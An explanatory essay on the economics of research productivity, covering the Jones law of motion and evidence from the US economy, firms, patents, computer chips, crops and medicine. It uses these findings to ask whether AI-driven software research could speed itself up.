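# Are ideas getting harder to find, and is it true of AI software?

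## How economists measure whether ideas get harder to find

Economists say that ideas are getting harder to find when it takes more and more research to keep something improving at a steady rate, whether that is a computer chip, a strain of wheat, a chess program or the productivity of a whole economy. The question was first asked about national growth. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) puts the growth of US income per person at about 2% a year for the past 150 years. That steadiness needs explaining, because the number of researchers changed enormously over the same period. The question has recently become important for AI too. If AI systems come to do the research that improves AI software, whether progress speeds up or gradually stops will depend largely on how fast that research gets harder.

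### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's proportional growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% in a year, and thirty years later it takes 4,000 to raise it by 2% in a year, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

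Bloom and colleagues mostly measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. They adjust for wages because wages rise as technology improves, so research productivity per dollar would fall even if a fixed number of researchers kept growth steady forever. The adjustment also roughly accounts for differences in talent, because if a field hires its best people first, later recruits earn less and add less to measured effort.

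The growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, assumed that research productivity is constant. A fixed number of researchers then produces exponential growth indefinitely, and a permanent research subsidy raises the growth rate permanently. This lasting effect of policy made the assumption attractive. But as Jones (1998) points out in *Growth*, a growing population supplies a growing number of researchers, so in these models the growth rate should itself keep rising exponentially.

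Jones pointed out in 1995 that US growth had been stable or even declining while research effort multiplied. Bloom and colleagues later estimated that research productivity in the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

In the late 1990s, several economists worked out a defense of the view that research productivity is constant. A larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers may spread out over the extra products, leaving the number working on each product, and their productivity, unchanged. National totals cannot show whether this happens, which is the main reason Bloom and colleagues turned to single technologies, where they could compare the improvement in each technology with the research aimed at it.

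### The law of motion

Jones replaced the constant with an equation that lets research productivity change as the technology advances. Economists call it the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology, E is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. β (beta), the difficulty exponent, sets how steeply further proportional improvement gets harder as A rises. λ (lambda), the duplication exponent, sets how much progress speeds up when effort rises at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The older models are the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1. When β is above zero, steady growth requires a growing research effort. Economists call theories of this kind semi-endogenous growth theories.

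Jones's original version has the absolute gain in A on the left, instead of the percentage gain, and A^φ on the right. It is the same equation with both sides multiplied by A, so φ (phi) equals 1 − β. This version makes it easier to see that past discoveries raise a researcher's absolute output when φ is positive and reduce it when φ is negative. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to A than a predecessor did, but the percentage gain per researcher still falls.

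Two examples, both with λ set to 1, show the effect of β. If β is 3, close to the estimate for the US economy, each doubling of A divides research productivity by 2³, so the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much effort. To keep A growing at 2% a year, effort has to grow at 6% a year, doubling about every twelve years. If β is 0.2, the estimate for the density of computer chips, each doubling of A raises the effort needed for the next 1% improvement by only 15%, and effort has to grow at 0.4% a year to keep A growing at 2%.

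| β (with λ = 1) | Cost of the next 1% after A doubles | Effort growth needed for 2% growth in A | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | none | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 0.4% a year | 5 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2% a year | 1 |
| 3 | 8 times | 6% a year | 1/3 |

The last column gives r, the returns to research, which equals λ divided by β. On a path of steady growth, A is proportional to E^r, so r is the number of times A eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Doubling the effort eventually makes the technology 26% better than it would otherwise have been if r = 1/3, and 32 times as good if r = 5.

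Research productivity falls at a rate equal to β multiplied by the growth rate of A, so it can fall quickly in a fast-moving technology even when β is small. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and 5.3% a year for the US economy. β is still far lower for chips, because chip density was growing at 35% a year and the economy's productivity at about 1.5%.

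### Three reasons for the fall

The explanation most people think of first is fishing out, in which researchers make the easy discoveries early and leave the harder ones. But past discoveries also make new ones easier by providing better tools and concepts. The equation combines both effects in β, so economists estimate their net effect.

Research also becomes less productive when people duplicate each other's work, as when two teams race for the same patent or ten laboratories try the same trick in the same month. This loss depends on how many people are searching at once, so it would shrink if some of them stopped, whereas an exhausted stock of easy discoveries does not refill. A λ below 1 represents the loss from duplication, but Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results. They argue that their wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits, and that a gradual expansion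 of research should cause less duplication than a sudden one. They also found no agreement in the literature on the right value. One economist had even considered a λ above 1, reasoning that researchers in a larger network help each other.

The choice of λ affects r less than one might expect, because when both series grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. For example, lowering λ from 1 to 3/4 would lower β from 3 to 2.25 and leave r at one third. The published values of β are therefore best read as values of 1/r.

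A third explanation is the burden of knowledge, an idea from the economist Benjamin Jones. In work from 2009 that Bloom and colleagues summarise, he documented that inventors' age at first patent was rising and that research teams were getting larger. He argued that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so researchers spend more of their careers catching up. This could happen even if researchers don't duplicate each other's work and good ideas are still plentiful.

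Because this burden grows as knowledge accumulates, β includes it too, and economists cannot separate it from fishing out using growth figures alone. Fishing out would affect human and automated researchers alike, but AI may not face the same training burden, because a laboratory that has trained one model can run many copies of it, each with the learning already in place. To the extent that long training explains the human figures, a β estimated from human researchers would be too high for automated ones.

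### Percentages or absolute gains

All of this depends on measuring ideas as percentages, which the economist Brad DeLong objected to. In *Must-Read* (2017), a short note on an early draft of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, he counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense. Bloom and colleagues had found in the draft that a doubling now took 25 times as many researchers. DeLong did not see why this should surprise anyone, since the latest doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first. By those figures, each researcher now adds over a million times as much density as a researcher did in the 1970s. In *Should-Read* (2017), DeLong asked why percentages should be the benchmark.

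If β and λ both equal 1 in the law of motion, every researcher adds the same absolute amount to A as the first one did. By the economists' definition, ideas are still getting harder to find, though most people would not describe it that way, because a 1% improvement takes twice as much research whenever A doubles.

Bloom and colleagues largely concede the objection to their wording. They call their definition convenient and say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They defend measuring in percentages because the dispute is about exponential growth. The older theories predicted that a constant number of researchers could sustain it, and percentage growth rates test that prediction. This seems a fair answer, provided readers keep the narrower question in mind.

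The objection is stronger for chips than for the US economy. For chips, φ is about 0.8, and absolute gains per researcher have risen sharply. For the US economy, Jones estimates a φ of about −2, which means that even absolute gains have become harder to achieve, so the conclusion does not depend on measuring gains in percentages.

For other technologies the unit is less obvious. Programmers rate chess engines in Elo points, a scale of playing strength on which a fixed gain might correspond to multiplying computing time by a fixed factor. A could be the rating, its logarithm or its exponential. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) propose choosing the version for which exponentially growing effort should eventually give exponentially growing A. This rule is sensible, but it makes the choice of unit depend on an expectation about how the technology behaves.

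### A quick estimate of r

Suppose that A and E each grow at a constant rate. The left side of the law of motion is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which happens only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

For chips, 35% divided by 7% gives an r of 5. This method is attractive because it needs only two average growth rates, which are the only data available in many fields.

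The estimate holds when research effort and technology have both been growing exponentially for long enough that their growth rates are steady. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. For example, if a field's research effort has been flat for ten years, its technology still improves, but more and more slowly. Dividing technology's growth rate by zero growth in effort would give infinite returns, whatever the true value of r.

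Jones derives a half-life for the approach to steady growth, which is the time A's growth rate takes to close half the gap to its long-run rate. If A starts growing at twice its long-run rate, the half-life is roughly 0.4 divided by the product of λ and the growth rate of effort. With λ at 1, this is about 6 years when effort grows by 7% a year, 14 years at 3%, and 200 years at 0.2%. A field where effort has barely grown may therefore be far from the steady growth that the quick estimate assumes.

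Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio can also be used when effort rises steadily but not exactly exponentially, as long as λ is fairly large. When λ is small, the ratio can be misleading, as in the case of the chess engine Stockfish, discussed later. Estimating β, λ and θ separately takes at least four observations of A over time, and more if the data are noisy.

How researchers count effort can matter as much as the method they use. For chess engines, they could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrower group starts small and can grow much faster. When effort grows faster, the same progress gives a lower estimate of r.

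### Why r = 1 matters

So far effort has come from outside the equation, as a number of people or a budget. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, takes A to be the efficiency of those systems, meaning how much research they do for a given amount of computation. Research effort is then E = cA, where c is the stock of hardware. Better software makes for more research, and more research makes for better software. Substituting cA for E in the law of motion gives

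growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, even without more hardware or people. If λ is smaller, each improvement brings less extra research than the next one requires, so growth slows. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate.

With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each doubling of A takes 57% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, then under the equation infinitely many doublings would take about two years and four months in total, though in practice some limit would intervene first. With β at 3, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before.

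The threshold also limits how A can be measured. If A were replaced by its square, every growth rate of A would double and so would r, so a technology with an r of 0.6 would have an r of 1.2 even though the technology itself hadn't changed. The derivation allows only the scale on which doubling A doubles the research that a given computer can do. An r estimated from the cost of training a model, or from chess, can therefore be compared with the threshold only to the extent that the measure moves in step with research output.

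Fixed hardware makes the test demanding. If the stock of computers also grows, effort rises faster than A, and acceleration requires a smaller contribution from the software. Jones analyses a related case in which machines do a share α of research tasks, people do the rest, and the economy keeps accumulating capital. Growth explodes once α reaches β, so if β is 2/3, automating two thirds of the tasks would be enough. Jones notes a difficulty for this model, which is that US growth has not risen even though computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for decades. However, nobody knows what growth would have been without them.

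The equation E = cA also assumes that research consists only of thinking, which makes the test too easy to pass. Epoch AI notes that experiments probably drive much of the progress in AI software, and that better software may not make them much cheaper to run. If so, effort would rise less than in proportion to A, and an r slightly above 1 would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

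## The US economy and its firms

The best-known estimate of r is for the US economy as a whole, and it is far below 1. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. Growth slowed by a factor of less than two, so most of the fall in productivity reflects the extra effort that went into keeping growth roughly where it was.

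At that pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the US would have to double its research effort just as often to keep growth steady. But effort grew by 4.3% a year, which doubles it about every 16 years, and growth gradually slowed.

### Output and effort

Bloom and colleagues measure output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. If the economy grows by 3% in a year and extra workers and machines explain 2 points of that, total factor productivity has grown by about 1%. They average these productivity growth rates by decade, using official figures for private business from 1950 onward and the economist Robert Gordon's estimates for the 1930s and 1940s.

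"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort using investment in intellectual property products, a line in the national accounts. Most of this investment is research and development, but it also includes spending on software, books, music and films. The paper then converts the total into a number of researchers using its usual wage adjustment.

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) gives a β of 3.4 in the 2017 working paper and 3.1 in the version published in 2020. Both imply an r of about 0.3. A quicker method, dividing TFP growth by the growth of effort, gives 0.35. The two methods would agree exactly only if growth had been steady.

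Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, about half the long-run pace. It rose slightly in the 1990s, when growth picked up.

Total factor productivity is also a residual, so it includes any change in output that measured labor and capital don't explain. Erdil and colleagues give the example of misallocation. If workers and capital move from badly run firms to well-run ones, total factor productivity rises even though nobody has discovered anything. Removing such gains would leave less growth for research to explain and lower r. Counting foreign research, a possible refinement Bloom and colleagues mention, would also lower r if foreign effort grew faster than American effort. But if regulation or weak competition held growth back, ideas improved faster than the productivity figures suggest, and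 r is higher than 0.3.

### New products and the records of firms

Perhaps growth comes mostly from inventing new kinds of product. Steam power gave way to electricity, and later came semiconductors and gene editing. Each kind might run into diminishing returns while the economy as a whole does not, because inventors keep creating new kinds.

Bloom and colleagues answer this with an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from adding new ones. A then stands for the number of products, and if research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers would still produce steady growth. The national figures contradict constant research productivity, because research effort rose 23-fold and growth did not rise.

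The remaining defense, from the late 1990s, is that the extra researchers spread out over new products. Bloom and colleagues tested this with data from Compustat, a database of companies listed on US stock exchanges. If each firm stands for roughly one product line, the theory predicts that research effort per firm will stay flat.

They began with 15,128 firms that reported research spending after 1980 and measured each firm's growth in four ways, averaged by decade. They kept only decades in which the firm grew, reasoning that shrinkage cannot be the result of innovation, and only firms with usable figures for at least two decades in a row. Effort per firm rose in every sample, by between 2.4% and 8.8% a year, and research productivity fell by between 4.2% and 14.5% a year. These are the results for firms with three decades of data:

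| Measure of firm growth | Growth of effort per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.7% | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Stock market value | 5.6% | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Employment | 6.9% | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Sales per worker | 2.4% | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Among firms with three decades of sales data, only 12% had rising research productivity and about 4% had roughly constant productivity. Under a looser rule that included shrinking firms, research productivity still fell six- to eightfold over three decades, instead of ninefold.

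This is good evidence against the claim that effort per firm stays flat, but weaker evidence about how hard discovery has become. A firm that spends a fixed share of its sales on research will show falling research productivity whenever its sales grow faster than wages, unless its growth keeps accelerating. Fast-growing young companies usually slow down as they mature, regardless of how their research goes. The values of r in the table are much higher than the national one mainly because the surviving firms' sales grew so fast, by about 10% a year. Some of that growth came at the expense of competitors, so these values are weak evidence of how a technology responds to research.

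### Refitting the national data

The national estimate of how steeply the returns to research fall depends on the assumption that research drives growth. Erdil and colleagues tested whether the US data can support that assumption. They fitted the law of motion to the data and compared the result with a version in which λ is zero, so that research effort has no effect.

Taking logarithms of the law of motion shows why this is difficult:

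log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log E

Estimating β and λ separately requires periods in which productivity and effort moved differently. In the US they rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, so only about 5% of the variation in one is independent of the other. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the information left in the series is equivalent to about three data points. They could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). If effort had no effect, chance would make it look at least this useful about 13% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

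Roughly flat growth alongside a 23-fold rise in research effort fits two very different accounts. In one, rising difficulty cancelled out the extra effort. In the other, growth would have come anyway, though few economists would conclude that research does nothing. An r of 0.3 follows only if we assume the first account and a λ that is not too small. If λ were 0.1, growth that was already near its steady rate would take about 160 years to close half the remaining gap, roughly twice the length of the whole record, and dividing one average growth rate by another would no longer measure r.

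Erdil and colleagues say that any measure of research effort should at least outperform the λ = 0 version of the model, which ignores research effort. They report that measures in many fields fail this test. More years of steady US growth would help little. Data on thousands of firms might help more, because some firms raise their research spending while others cut it.

### Counting patents

Two teams have used confidential Census Bureau records of this kind to argue that research has not become less productive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first circulated in 2025, object that the usual method infers ideas from growth without observing them, on the assumption that ideas and output always grow in step. They use patents to count ideas, and measure separately how many ideas research produces and how much growth accompanies those ideas.

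The data link US patents to nearly every private employer outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. Research spending roughly tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which matches the original puzzle. But patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–2016. Adjusting for wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make the rise larger, since skilled wages grew faster than prices.

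Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar ended the period lower than they began. This matters for the Compustat results, because listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to 30%, as the share of software, wholesale and professional-services firms grew.

A patent can be trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms. They separately counted what they call breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar over the whole period, though breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back sharply. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter what a patent means, and a simple ratio of patents to dollars cannot correct for that.

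How far this contradicts the national result depends on how much each patent raises productivity. If each one raises it by a fixed percentage, as an idea does in Bloom and colleagues' definition, then research productivity rose. In that case, the roughly fourfold increase in patenting that these figures imply should have raised growth about fourfold. Growth did not rise that much, so either the average patent's effect on productivity shrank or other forces cancelled the gain.

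Suppose instead that each patent adds a fixed amount to a stock of knowledge. If that stock grew by more than 50% over those 35 years, which takes growth of only a little over 1% a year, the percentage gain per research dollar fell. Under this assumption, patents per dollar can rise even when β is above zero.

Fort and colleagues next compared each firm with itself over time. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% produced about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. These results concern λ for individual firms and don't determine β. In their equation, the stock of ideas has the exponent 1 − β and affects all firms alike, so its effect appears in the average level of patenting in each five-year period, after accounting for research spending. That average would rise in proportion to the stock of ideas if β were 0, stay flat if β were 1, and fall steeply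 if β were 3.

Fort and colleagues estimated these averages in 18 ways, using different measures of patents and research. The averages were flat, rising or mixed in 15 cases and fell significantly in two. These results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3, at least when ideas are measured in patents, but many of them would fit a β near 1. One of the two significant declines came from the most obvious comparison, patents granted against research spending, and Fort and colleagues accept that it somewhat supports the view that patents are getting harder to find.

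### From patents to growth

The link between patents and sales per worker did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that patenting firms had in common, regardless of their own patents, rose until the early 1990s and then declined. In a related estimate, patents accounted for about 27% of patenting firms' growth in total sales over the four decades.

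These are correlations. A firm with a promising new market may patent more and grow faster without the patents causing the growth. Fort and colleagues also concede that their results predict more patents from more research, which is different from a faster-growing stock of patents. A firm with a larger stock needs more new patents to increase it by 10%.

They suggest several reasons for the weaker common growth. Dominant firms may have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas, or firms may have moved production abroad, where US sales figures miss it. They do not test these explanations against each other. The first matters because much of an idea's value to the economy comes from other firms using it. If new ideas now help other firms less, the national measure correctly records a lower payoff to research, even though the inventors' own returns have held up. *Ideas Aren't Getting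 Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk, has also brought a market explanation to a wider audience, arguing that ideas may have become harder to sell.

### Rising returns and faster obsolescence

The other rebuttal, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), measures how much a firm's research raises the productivity of its factories, without relying on patents. It uses more than 670,000 yearly observations of US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018, and compares plants in the same narrow industry whose parent firms had spent different amounts on research the year before.

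In the first period, up to 1991, doubling research spending was associated with about 0.7% higher productivity (an elasticity of 0.010). From 2008 to 2018, it was associated with about 1.3% higher productivity (an elasticity of 0.019). This association might arise because successful firms have more money for research, so Ando and colleagues repeated the estimate using only the research spending predicted from changes in tax credits. The elasticities were the same.

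These numbers measure only a firm's advantage over others in its industry, so they leave out whatever the whole industry learns from its members' research. For that reason, they don't imply an r of 0.01 or 0.02 in the law of motion, where r is the percentage gain in A from a one percent increase in E. Ando and colleagues also measure output by revenue, so a firm that uses its research to charge higher prices looks more productive.

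The financial return rose more sharply. If knowledge loses 15% of its commercial value each year, an extra dollar of accumulated research brought in 8.8 cents of revenue a year in the first period and 23.5 cents in the last. The two sides partly measure different things. A 1% improvement is worth $10 million to a firm with sales of $1 billion and $100 million to a firm ten times the size. The larger firm can spend ten times as much on that 1% and earn the same return per dollar, but Bloom and colleagues would record a tenfold fall in research productivity.

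The same arithmetic weakens another of the paper's arguments. Ando and colleagues say that if research productivity had fallen by 8% to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but budgets grew instead. However, a growing market can justify paying more for each percentage point of growth, which is how Bloom and colleagues explain the heavy spending on chip research.

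If research has become more rewarding, firms should do more of it until the extra return disappears. To explain why they haven't, Ando and colleagues checked the usual costs. Real interest rates fell from 6.9% in 1982 to 1.2% in 2018, and tax treatment became more generous. Both changes should have lowered the return that firms require. They also found no sign that adjusting research budgets had become harder or that large employers had gained power over researchers' pay. By elimination, they concluded that innovations now lose their value faster because rivals replace them sooner. As a separate check, they estimated how much firms cut research when competitors spend more, and inferred that obsolescence has risen sharply since 1990.

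Faster obsolescence would slow the build-up of useful knowledge inside each firm, and Ando and colleagues argue that this reduces how much research contributes to productivity growth. It can explain only part of the national slowdown, because a firm's knowledge often becomes obsolete when a competitor makes a better product, which benefits the economy. In the 1980s, Lotus's spreadsheet program made the earlier VisiCalc obsolete. The research behind VisiCalc lost its commercial value, but customers had a better spreadsheet.

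The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bloom and colleagues themselves listed defensive research, which incumbents do to protect their market position, and cuts to publicly funded basic science as possible causes of falling research productivity. Fort and colleagues thank both Bloom and Jones for comments. Neither side disputes that the US now spends far more on research for about the same growth. They disagree about whether the cause lies in research itself or in what happens to the ideas it produces.

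An AI company that finds a more efficient way to train its models can use it at once, and it keeps the gain even if a competitor finds something better the next month. If slow diffusion and rivalry explain much of the national decline, then a β of about 3 exaggerates how fast discovery itself gets harder, and an r of 0.3 is too pessimistic for AI software. Neither rebuttal estimates how much of the decline these two factors explain.

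## Computer chips, crops and medicine

Market power and slow diffusion matter less in studies of single technologies. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, does not depend on how fast rivals copy each other. Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crop yields and medicine, and found falling research productivity almost everywhere. But returns diminish much faster in some fields than in others.

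### Computer chips

Manufacturers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. That is growth of about 35% a year, which Bloom and colleagues treat as constant up to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of about 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and adjusted it for wages. Effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by 6.8% a year.

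That is a faster fall than in the US economy as a whole. Yet β is about 7/35, or 0.2, the lowest value in the study apart from one odd result for cotton.

The two findings are consistent because β measures how much research productivity falls for a given amount of progress, and chips progressed much more than corn. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and a 15% rise in difficulty with each doubling compounds to a factor of 18. Corn yields rose only about 1.7-fold between 1969 and 2009, less than one doubling, yet the productivity of research on corn seed fell 52-fold.

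When a technology improves at a steady rate, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as research effort grows, whatever β is. The 6.8% therefore reflects how quickly companies expanded chip research. β determines how much progress that expansion produced. If β had been 3, the same growth in effort would have sustained density growth of only 2.3% a year, doubling density every thirty years.

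The expansion also used up the easier improvements sooner. If companies had kept research effort at its 1971 level, then with β at 0.2 and λ at 1, density growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and research productivity would have fallen only fourfold.

### Which firms count

Alexey Guzey and coauthors have objected that the chip result depends on which firms' spending counts as research effort. It does, as revisions to the paper show. In a draft from January 2017, Bloom and colleagues reported a 78-fold rise in effort. By September they had used patent records to estimate the chip research done by conglomerates such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba, and the estimated rise fell to 18-fold. Leaving out firms that were already doing a lot of research in 1971 understates the starting level and so overstates the growth.

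Dividing each growth rate of effort by the 35% growth in density shows how much the choice of firms matters for β and r:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Broad count | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Main estimate in the draft | 78-fold | 10.1% | 0.29 | 3.5 |
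| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD only, in the draft | 1,382-fold | 16.8% | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The highest estimate of the rise in effort is over 170 times the lowest, but r falls only from about 7 to about 2 because it depends on yearly growth rates. For r to fall to 1, effort would have had to grow about three-million-fold, as density did.

The extreme rows are also the least believable. In 1971 Intel was three years old and did 0.4% of the industry's chip research, so the later growth in its research mostly reflects the rise of one company. The narrow count may instead understate the growth in research. It weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the count leaves out most of what Intel spent in later years.

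The research blog Nintil tested the objection with the same data. It left out Intel and other chip designers and counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment makers, whose work is closest to fitting more transistors into less space. Their wage-adjusted effort rose about 8-fold, which Nintil took as confirming the narrow count. But that rise took 20 years instead of 43, so effort grew 10.5% a year, which gives a β of 0.3 and an r of 3.3. TSMC was a young company at the start of the period, so the industry's effort probably grew more slowly than this.

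Nintil also suggested that Intel may have become worse at research. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel raised its research spending 6.7-fold and AMD only 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors improved sixfold on one speed test, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. The comparison is suggestive at best, because AMD started far behind and its budget leaves out much of the research behind its chips, which TSMC makes.

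The choice of output measure matters about as much as the choice of firms. Transistor counts are the most favorable measure, and Nintil notes that others, such as computations per dollar, have slowed. A measure that grew half as fast would give half the r, so the figure of 5 applies only to transistor density.

### Crop yields

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth, smoothed to remove the effects of weather, with public and private research spending. One measure of spending included only breeding and genetic modification, and a broader one added research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

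| Crop | Effort growth per year, breeding only | β | Effort growth per year, with crop protection | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 7.8% | 7.2 | 4.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 7.9% | 6.3 | 5.0% | 3.8 |
| Cotton | 5.9% | 2.5 | 1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat | 4.5% | 6.8 | 1.7% | 3.7 |

Excluding the negative value, β ranges from 2.5 to 7.2, so r is between 0.14 and 0.4. Doubling research effort would eventually raise yields by 10% to 32%. Breeding research on corn and soybeans grew slightly faster than chip research but produced far less progress.

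The negative value for cotton comes from the broader count. Research effort rose only 1.7-fold over 40 years while yield growth nearly tripled, so research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. That would imply that each advance in cotton made the next one easier, but a single crop over four decades is too little evidence for this conclusion, especially since farm yields also depend on weather, pests and what farmers apply to their fields.

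Breeders also work on traits other than yield, such as pest resistance, which may save a farmer money on pesticide without producing a larger harvest. The economist Matt Clancy, in What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts this objection but doubts that it could explain the whole fall in research productivity. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share of it aimed at yields would have had to drop by 83% to 95%. Clancy also points out that cotton and wheat had long periods when both research effort and yield growth stayed roughly constant.

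In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) make a more basic criticism, that Bloom and colleagues treat research as raising productivity almost at once and forever. A new wheat variety takes years to breed and more years to spread, and then pests and diseases evolve to overcome it. In the models Alston and Pardey prefer, the effect of research builds up slowly and disappears after 35 to 50 years.

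Alston and Pardey are surely right about how farming works, but this changes the estimate of r less than one might expect. If research effort grows steadily by 5% a year, it was growing at the same rate twenty years earlier, so dividing yield growth by effort growth gives the same answer with or without the lag. The lag matters when effort has grown unevenly. Their model also implies that obsolescence eventually stops a constant flow of research from producing any growth, because researchers spend all their effort replacing what has stopped working. Steady growth then requires ever more research, which is also what Bloom and colleagues concluded. Much of the dispute is about whether to call this a fall in research productivity.

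Crops are a poor guide to software because crop varieties can become obsolete, for example when a fungus evolves, while algorithms don't become less efficient in this way. Some of the rising spending on agricultural research therefore goes to keeping yields at their current level.

Alston and Pardey's records of wheat breeding are a bigger problem for the estimates. The number of senior wheat-breeding scientists in their records has stayed at around 200 since the 1970s, and spending adjusted for research costs has risen only moderately. Bloom and colleagues estimate that breeding effort rose sixfold between 1969 and 2009. If effort was flat, research productivity fell only as much as yield growth, which roughly halved. β for wheat would then be about 1.8 instead of 6.8, and r about 0.55. A count of senior scientists leaves out technicians and equipment, so the true figure is probably in between.

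The same records show farmers adopting about 70 new wheat varieties a year by the mid-2010s, up from between 20 and 30 a year in the two decades after 1985. The number of new varieties per dollar of accumulated research spending has held steady or risen since the early 1990s, which Alston and Pardey take as evidence that breeders have not become less productive. However, wheat yields kept rising by roughly the same amount each year, so the percentage gains shrank. The number of new varieties, like the number of patents, does not measure how much each one contributes, and many of the new varieties may only have kept pace with new pests.

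### Medicine

Medical progress is harder to measure, and Bloom and colleagues tried two ways. The first was to count the new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Approvals showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while the drug industry's research effort rose 9-fold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level.

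A count of drugs gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024), a census of published trials, calls the usual measures of the industry's productivity somewhat crude. It also cites findings that the cost of developing a drug was roughly constant between 2000 and 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in productivity.

The second scale was years of life saved. For each disease, Bloom and colleagues multiplied together the share of deaths it causes, the years lost when someone dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. They measured effort by counting scientific publications about the disease or, more narrowly, only those reporting clinical trials.

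| Disease | Period | Fall in years saved per publication | Fall in years saved per clinical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

The result for all cancers depends heavily on the measure of effort. Research productivity per publication fell only slightly over the thirty years. Productivity per trial fell much further, because the number of trials grew 14-fold while other publications grew 3.5-fold. Neither count measures effort well if the size of a typical trial or publishing habits changed over that time.

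Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine. Life expectancy has risen by a fairly constant number of years per decade, so they measure progress in years instead of percentages, and β would therefore depend on the choice of unit.

Comparing only the first and last years also hides that cancer research became substantially more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, before becoming less productive. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over 1. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 to less than 1.

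Part of this hump may come from how the cancer figures measure progress. They use five-year survival after diagnosis, which improves when doctors find tumors earlier, even if patients die no later. Mammography spread during the 1980s, so it may have inflated the gains for breast cancer in those years. Delays between research and treatment could also produce a hump, if work done in the 1960s began to save lives twenty years later.

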